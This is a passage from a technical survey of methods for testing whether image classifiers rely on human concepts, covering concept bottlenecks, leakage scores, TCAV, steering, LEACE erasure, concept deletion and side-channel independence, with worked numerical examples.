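With p = 1%, this is 0.08 bits. Yet correcting the concept can increase the average squared error by any amount.

Correcting a concept can make the class prediction unreliable because the side channel stays fixed. Suppose a branch hides a jay's crown, so the model predicts "no blue crown". The side channel indicates that the crown is hidden, and the class head has learned that this combination usually means a jay. If a person corrects the concept to "blue crown", the class head receives a combination that never occurred in training, and it could predict any class.

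The theorem shows that such harm is possible, but not that it is common. It also allows errors of unlimited size, whereas classification errors are bounded. If the outputs are yes-or-no values, correcting a concept that is wrong in 1% of images changes the outputs for only those images, so class accuracy can fall by at most one percentage point. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that the two conditions are not enough by themselves, because the result depends on how the class head uses the outputs.

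Verghese and colleagues found that the term Espinosa Zarlenga proposed reduced the harm from corrections when they corrected every concept, but not reliably when they corrected only some, as people usually would. Less complete concept sets were associated with more harm. The researchers added a penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the class loss. Together, the two terms made harmful corrections much rarer and less harmful, with little effect on concept or class accuracy.

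### Models with leakage scores near zero

A low leakage score does not prove faithfulness in either sense. The formula compares only amounts of information, so an output can score low while detecting the wrong concept. Suppose the output named "blue crown" in the four-species example responded to crests instead. It would give 1 bit about the species, as much as the true value of "blue crown", so its concept-to-label leakage would be 0, even though it would be wrong about the crown for half of the birds.

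A low leakage score also does not show that the class prediction depends on the concepts. The leakage formulas measure only the information in the concept outputs, not information that reaches the class prediction by another route. The energy-based model that Skirzyński and colleagues tested, for example, predicts the class directly from its encoding of the image until someone corrects a concept. Such a model could score near zero even if its concept outputs had no effect on the predicted class.

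## Testing whether the class decision depends on the concept

Suppose that a layer has two activations, that the score for "blue jay" has the class weights w = (2, 0), and that a probe reads "blue crown" along v = (0, 1). The probe may be right about every photograph. But adding v to the activations changes the class score by

w · v = 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0

so the concept is perfectly readable and has no effect on the decision. With class weights of (2, 0.5), the same step would raise the score by 0.5. Fitting a probe never involves the class weights, so even a perfect probe score cannot tell these two networks apart.

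A side concept head permits the weights (2, 0), because the concept loss acts on v, the class loss acts on w, and neither has a term that links them. Concept labels make "blue crown" available to the class head, which need not use it if other activations identify the species equally well. In a bottleneck, the class head receives only the concept outputs, so every decision goes through them. But any single concept may still have a weight of zero, and because of leakage, an output can affect the class through information other than its concept.

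### The gradient score

Kim and colleagues measure dependence with a derivative. If h<sub>k</sub>(a) is the score for class k, its sensitivity to a concept with the vector v is

S = ∇h<sub>k</sub>(a) · v

S is the rate at which the class score changes as the activations begin to move along v. It is 0 for the first set of class weights above and 0.5 for the second. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of images of a class for which S is positive. If moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 80 of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.8.

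Even a random set of images yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the concept's vector many times, typically 500, against different random images and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues instead compare the scores with those of vectors fitted to random images, whose scores often average close to 0.5.

The TCAV score uses only the sign of S for each image. If the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, S is the same for every image, so the TCAV score is either 0 or 1. Class weights of (2, 0.001) and (2, 0.5) both give a score of 1. A negligible effect can therefore get the highest score and pass the significance test, as long as its sign is consistent.

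The result also depends on which vector represents the concept. In the earlier example with varying brightness, a blue crown added (1, 0) to the activations, but the best probe had the weights (1, −0.8). If the class weights are (0.8, 1), the sensitivity along the probe's vector is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, although a real blue crown raises the score by 0.8. If the class weights are (0, 1), the sensitivity is negative, although a real blue crown has no effect on the score. The difference of averages avoids both errors in this example.

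Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, object that a gradient is only a first-order approximation, so it may be misleading for larger changes. They also want to know whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for a class. Fever is necessary for predicting flu if the network predicts flu only for patients with fever, and sufficient if it predicts flu for every patient with fever. To find out, they retrain a copy of the rest of the network to detect the concept from the same activations. If the copy cannot learn the concept, they argue, the original could not have used it.

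That is a reasonable way to rule a concept out, given enough examples, but it is harder to rule one in. If every jay has a blue crown, a blue crown is "necessary" in this sense for the answer "jay", even when the class weights are (2, 0).

Cosine similarity between concept vectors also doesn't show whether the classifier uses the concepts, because it weights every direction in activation space equally. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) instead weight directions by the gradient of the class score near the decision boundary. For example, if the class weights are (2, 0), the direction (0, 1) has a length of zero under this weighting. They used simulated data to test whether the weighting helps detect a hidden concept that distorts the relation between two known ones. The weighted similarity was clearly higher when such a concept was present, while the ordinary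 one showed no significant difference.

### Captions planted in training images

To check a test of dependence, researchers need a network whose dependence on a concept they already know. Kim and colleagues approximated this by adding captions to training images. They report that TCAV scores closely tracked how much the networks relied on the captions, but that people could not see this from heat maps of important pixels.

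*Visual-TCAV* (2024) repeats the experiment with a method that estimates how much a concept contributed to a class score. The classes were cucumbers, taxis and zebras, and the captions were letter tags such as "T" and "C". Several networks were trained on sets with different percentages of tagged images, then tested on 200 pictures per class with the wrong tag. Accuracy on these pictures indicates whether a network relied on the tag or the rest of the picture, because a network that used only the tag would get them all wrong, while one that ignored it would do as well as on untagged pictures.

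The estimated contributions mostly followed this pattern. As accuracy on the wrongly tagged pictures rose, the zebra's contribution rose and the "C" tag's fell. This is good evidence that such scores can detect a strong shortcut, but weaker evidence that they work for crown colour, because a letter is easy to detect and the experiment varied its influence over a wide range. Accuracy is also only a rough standard of comparison, because it shows whether the tag or the animal had more influence on the decision, and a network may use both.

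### Correcting concept outputs by hand

Changing a concept output in a bottleneck and recomputing the class tests whether the class depends on that concept. If "blue crown" has a weight of 3 in the jay score, correcting its output from 0.2 to 1 raises the score by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The same correction to a side head leaves the score unchanged.

The test shows that the class depends on the output, but not that the output follows the crown. Corrections can also fail for reasons other than a lack of dependence, including leakage. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) says that how well corrections work depends on how much the model uses the concepts, whether the corrected values resemble those it was trained on, and how it is built. The paper adds that a model can respond well to corrections while a side channel still carries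 much of the information about the class.

In the model from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, for example, the side channel keeps the value computed from the image, so it can outweigh the correction.

Alshami and colleagues combine three of their CBM-Bench scores into an "intervention risk":

risk = leakage + (1 − pointing score) + (1 − purity)

Soft bottlenecks had a higher risk than hard ones but were often more accurate. The formula measures less than its name suggests, because none of its three terms involves correcting a concept and checking what happens to the class. The paper describes the measure as a heuristic that should not replace its individual terms.

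### Moving activations along a direction

Networks without a bottleneck allow a similar test. Steering adds a multiple of a concept vector to the activations at one layer,

a′ = a + αv

and lets the rest of the network compute its output from a′. Unlike the gradient score, it measures the effect of a step of realistic size.

Nolting and colleagues steered their gorilla network along the probe's direction for sex. The network turns each picture into 256 numbers, and two pictures match if their numbers are similar. Nolting and colleagues shifted a picture's activations towards the opposite sex, found the five most similar pictures of other gorillas, and took the most common gorilla among them as the match. With α = 16, the match changed from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex for 24% of the pictures. Shifting the activations along random directions of the same length produced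 this change for less than 4%.

The test excluded other pictures of the same gorilla because they lie so close together that steering could not otherwise have changed the match. The result therefore shows that the direction affects which other gorilla the network matches most closely, but not that recognising individuals, the network's actual task, requires information about sex.

The random control is also fairly weak. In a space with 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.04 with any given direction that matters to the network, so we would expect steering along it to have little effect. Steering along another feature of gorillas, such as body size, would be a stricter comparison.

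A large push can produce activations unlike those for any real image. The network was not trained on such activations, so a change in its output may be poor evidence of how it handles real images. Nolting and colleagues checked for this by measuring how far each steered image's final vector was from its nearest neighbour among the vectors of ordinary images. They counted a steered image as degraded if this distance was greater than for 99% of ordinary images. With a push of strength α = 16, less than 1% of the steered images were degraded. Stronger pushes changed more matches, but almost all the steered images were then degraded.

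Steering by age worked less well, although probes could detect age almost as well as sex. It had substantial effects only after many vectors had already left the normal range. Gorillas with the same age label formed tighter clusters, which would make it harder to move a picture from one cluster to the other without taking it outside both.

The distance check is useful, but it covers only the network's final output. Activations could be unrealistic at the layer where they are pushed and still produce an ordinary-looking output.

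Steering can also miss a concept that the network uses. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that encodes "animal or vehicle" identically in two activations. If the probe reads the first and the class head reads the second, pushing along the probe's vector (1, 0) does not affect the class. A probe with a penalty on large weights would tend to spread its weight over both copies. Tucker and colleagues instead hide a random part of the activations from the probe at each training step, so it has to learn every copy.

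Researchers tested this on a small network that classified about 51% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. They shifted its activations until a probe correctly identified each picture as showing an animal or a vehicle. The network's accuracy rose to 53% with an ordinary linear probe, 54% with a linear probe trained on partly hidden activations, and higher still with a two-layer probe. The gains are small, perhaps because the network already seldom confused animals with vehicles, but they show that it used at least some of the information the probes had found.

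### Erasing a direction

One can also remove a concept, rather than add it, and check whether the network's decisions change. Amnesic probing, a method from research on language models, fits a linear probe for the concept, removes the component of the activations along the probe's vector, and repeats both steps until no linear probe can detect the concept. If the output then changes more than it does after removing the same number of random directions, the network probably used the removed information.

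Removing one direction is often not enough. In the brightness example, the best probe classifies the crown correctly 85% of the time. After we remove its direction (1, −0.8), the average activations with and without a blue crown still differ, and a new probe is correct 62% of the time. Removing a second direction erases all information about the crown, but this layer has only two activations, so it also erases the information about brightness.

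LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does the job in one step, with the smallest average squared change that leaves no linear trace of the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the formula is

a′ = a − (w · (a − μ) / w · δ) δ

where μ is the average of all activations, δ is the difference between the averages with and without the concept, and w is the inverse covariance matrix of the activations times δ. It therefore measures the concept along a reading direction and subtracts it along the writing direction. In the example, w points along (1, −0.8) and δ is (1, 0), so the second activation keeps its value and the brightness remains readable.

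Even this method can't remove a concept without affecting others correlated with it. In the earlier portraits, 80% of the people with beards wore neckties, compared with 20% of the others. The first activation is 1 for a beard, and the second is 1 for a necktie. LEACE has to remove every linear clue to the beard, so it has to change the necktie activation too.

| Portrait | Before | After erasing "beard" |
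|---|---|---|
| Beard and necktie | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.7) |
| Beard only | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.3) |
| Necktie only | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.3) |
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.3) |

If the class score equals the second activation, the network does not use the beard to compute it. Yet erasing the beard from the activations changes every score by 0.3, so a researcher could easily conclude that the beard mattered. Setting only the first activation to a constant would not change the scores, but a probe could still predict the beard from the necktie with 80% accuracy.

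One approach is to estimate the erasure using images in which the two concepts are independent, editing them if necessary. The difference of averages is then (1, 0), and erasing it does not affect neckties. Another approach is to make the concept vectors orthogonal first, as Erogullari and colleagues did before removing the printed time from portraits.

Erasure can also miss a dependence. LEACE removes what a linear probe can detect, but the rest of the network is usually nonlinear and may be able to recover the concept from what is left.

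### Deleting concepts from a bottleneck

Alshami and colleagues deleted concepts from bottleneck models by setting their values to 0 before the class head. For each class, they ranked the concepts by how much deleting each one changed the correct class's score, then deleted them in that order. The table gives the average accuracy over the whole process, from all concepts to none. The percentages in brackets, calculated from the published figures, compare this average with the model's accuracy before any deletion. A low value means accuracy fell quickly.

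| Model | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embeddings | 0.465 (64%) | 0.502 (67%) | 0.417 (51%) |
| Ordinary soft bottleneck | 0.097 (14%) | 0.062 (9%) | 0.111 (14%) |
| Soft, with extra penalty | 0.114 (15%) | 0.089 (12%) | 0.143 (17%) |
| Three hard bottlenecks | 0.071–0.088 (10–12%) | 0.008–0.010 (8–11%) | 0.112–0.191 (22–27%) |

Concept embeddings were by far the least sensitive on all three datasets. Alshami and colleagues take this to mean that these models spread the evidence for a class over many concepts. That seems likely, given how much information each embedding can hold.

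They also conclude that hard bottlenecks rely more heavily on a few concepts than soft ones do, but the bracketed figures do not support this as a general rule. On PartImageNet, the hard models' averages are tiny mainly because their accuracy was already very low. On Pascal-Part, the hard models kept more of their original accuracy than two of the three soft models did.

The order of deletion depends on the true class, so it leaks information about the correct answer. This matters most in the companion test, which starts with an empty bottleneck and restores concepts one at a time. Restoring the concepts that matter most for jays first, for example, makes "jay" a likely prediction. On CUB, the ordinary soft bottleneck averaged 74% accuracy over that process, although its accuracy with all concepts in place was only 70%.

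A value of 0 also means different things in different models. A hard output of 0 means "absent", but an embedding of zeros represents neither "present" nor "absent", and the class head may never have received anything like it. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, consider this a general flaw of deletion tests, because nobody can guarantee that a chosen value removes a concept completely without disturbing the others, or that the result resembles real activations. They cite work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features.

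Some models make it unnecessary to estimate a concept's importance by deleting it. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds a network whose class score is exactly the sum of contributions from its concepts. The score splits this way because the layers have no added constants and each multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input. The concepts are unlabelled patterns that a sparse autoencoder (a network that describes activations with a few active features) found in the layer. For one picture of a school bus, the concept for yellow contributed 4.3% of the score. On ImageNet, accuracy was less than 3 percentage points lower than with the same kind of network without the concepts.

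Even when the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the output, removing a concept can change the output by a different amount than its contribution. For example, one unit of this kind multiplies a weighted sum by the cosine similarity between its weights and its input. With two equal weights (scaled to a total length of 1) and the input (3, 4), the output is 4.9, of which the second concept contributes 2.8. Removing that concept lowers the output by 3.4, to 1.5, because the cosine similarity also falls.

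Parchami-Araghi and colleagues nevertheless found that deleting concepts in order of their contributions reduced the class score and accuracy faster than other orders. In one middle layer, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions because a small set of concepts contributed to every decision. When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, deleting the rest in order of contribution still had a greater effect than other orders.

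### Changing the image itself

Every test so far intervenes inside the network, so it depends on having the right vector or output for the concept. Changing the image avoids this dependence. If recolouring only the crown changes the class, the decision depends on crown colour, however the network encodes it.

*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) automated such changes for ImageNet and the scene dataset Places-365. Existing segmentation networks found every region that showed a concept such as "road" or "wheel", and a style-transfer program gave the region a new look, turning roads snowy or wheels wooden. The researchers counted the pictures that the classifier recognised before the change but not after it. A large drop in recognised cars after roads are changed suggests that the classifier uses roads to recognise cars. The drop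 could also occur because the altered pictures look unnatural. Altering another region of the same size would help to rule this out.

They then changed how the network handles a concept, editing the weights of one layer of a VGG16 network so that the layer's output for snowy road matched its earlier output for ordinary road. The edit needed only one altered picture, of a police van, but it reduced errors on real photographs of several other kinds of vehicle in snow. This is good evidence that the layer handled snow similarly for different classes, and that its handling of snow affected the class decisions. Accuracy on other pictures with snow fell only slightly, from 92.3% to 91.1%.

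Their second case resembles the planted captions, except that nobody had planted the text in the training data. If someone sticks a paper label reading "iPod" on a household object, CLIP classifies the object as an iPod. In their test, they corrected all of these errors by editing one layer so that the written word had the same effect as a blank patch.

Editing a concept in an image can show that the class decision depends on it, but not whether the effect passes through a particular concept direction. Suppose that changing a crown from brown to blue shifts the activations by (0.5, 1). With class weights of (2, 0), the jay score rises by 1, so the decision depends on the crown color. But if a probe reads crown color along (0, 1), steering along that direction would not change the score. Comparing image edits with steering can therefore show that a network uses a concept through a different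 part of its activations from the one an explanation identifies.

### How well an explanation reproduces the output

An explanation of the form "yellow counts 3, wheels count 2" implies a calculation. Kumar and Ahuja test explanations by doing that calculation and comparing the result with the network's real output. For each class i, they compute

ŷ<sub>i</sub> = sum over concepts k of (importance of k for class i) × (reading of concept k)

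They then measure the average error in the class scores and half the sum of the absolute errors in the class probabilities. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the explanation implies 0.9 and 0.1, the second error, which can be at most 1, is 0.2.

Earlier measures of this kind converted the concept readings back into activations and ran the original classifier on those. They never used the stated importances, so an explanation with random importances could score perfectly. Kumar and Ahuja showed this with an explanation taken from the weights of a network's last layer. When they replaced its importances with random numbers, the error stayed at 0 under one earlier measure but rose from 0 to 0.86 under their own. Another earlier measure, which trains an extra network with a million parameters, gave 98% agreement when both the concepts and their importances were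 random. This is the same effect as in the bottlenecks with random concepts, where a trained class head could reconstruct the original activations.

They applied the measure to seven methods that find concepts without labels, allowing five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 that recognised 101 kinds of object. The explanations from four of the methods implied the same top class as the network for about 99% of images. Their probability errors still ranged from 0.20, for a sparse autoencoder, to 0.63, so agreement on the top class is evidently a poor test of a concept-based explanation. One reason for the errors is that many of the methods find the concepts for a class using only images of that class, which makes the concept readings unreliable on other images.

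The measure works only at the last layer, where the real score is a weighted sum, and it does not check whether a concept is named correctly. A good match also does not prove that the score depends on the concept. If the two activations in the opening example were equal in every image, the explanation "2 × blue crown" would reproduce the jay score perfectly, even though the class weights are (2, 0). Only a case in which the two activations differ could reveal the error.

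### Paths around the concepts

A model with a side channel predicts the class from the concept outputs c and some extra unlabelled values z. Debot and Marra measure how much it needs the extra values by making each prediction twice, once normally and once with the side channel disconnected from the image. To disconnect it, they can average the class prediction over the values that z takes for the training images:

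P(class | c) = average over training images of P(class | c, z)

Each z then comes from a real image, which is more realistic than setting z to 0, although z may not fit the concepts it is paired with. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which the two predictions agree. The paper gives a confidence interval for the score based on the number of test images. For a score of 60% on 1,000 images, it states a 95% interval of 58 to 62%, but its formula gives 56 to 64%, which is about twice as wide.

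Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on adding two handwritten digits, where the digits are the concepts and fully determine the answer. The class loss does not favor the concepts over a side channel that is just as easy to use.

Debot and Marra then added a penalty for disagreement between the two predictions. With this penalty, models with a flexible class head could reach high accuracy on the digits without the side channel, but models with a linear class head could not, because a weighted sum of concepts cannot express every rule. A side channel can supply the missing combinations of concepts, so a model may need one even when its concepts are complete.

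On celebrity faces, the penalty barely reduced the accuracy of a linear model that predicted "young" (84.75%, compared with 84.94% without it). The model's largest weights moved from unlabelled side-channel values to concepts such as grey hair. Models trained with the penalty also responded better to manual corrections.

A high score can still be misleading when one class is common. If a model normally predicts "young" for 80% of faces and always predicts "young" without its side channel, the two predictions agree 80% of the time, even though the concepts have no effect on the prediction made without the side channel.

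*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a simpler method. It switches off the whole side channel at random during training so that the class head cannot rely on it. Users can also switch the channel off after training to get predictions from the concepts alone. In Debot and Marra's comparison, random switching reduced dependence on the side channel less than their penalty did.

*Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (Ye and Cui, February 2026) suggests another way to make a network use a labelled concept without a bottleneck. Ye and Cui reserved 16 of the 3,072 activations at each layer of a small language model for five topics, such as dogs and programming. They first supplied the correct values while the model learned to write text, then trained the model to produce the values itself. After training, overwriting the 16 activations changed what the model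 wrote about. With "dogs" and "programming" switched on, the model responded to a request for a funny story with one about a dog learning to code.

The average accuracy of linear probes at detecting the five topics from the remaining activations fell from 82% to 72%, compared with a fall from 87% to 85% for a topic without reserved activations. The model had therefore lost part of its own encoding, though far from all of it. Ye and Cui attribute this to efficiency, since a second copy of the same information wastes space. The order of training probably matters too, because the model could use correct values before it had to produce them, unlike a model with an ordinary side head.
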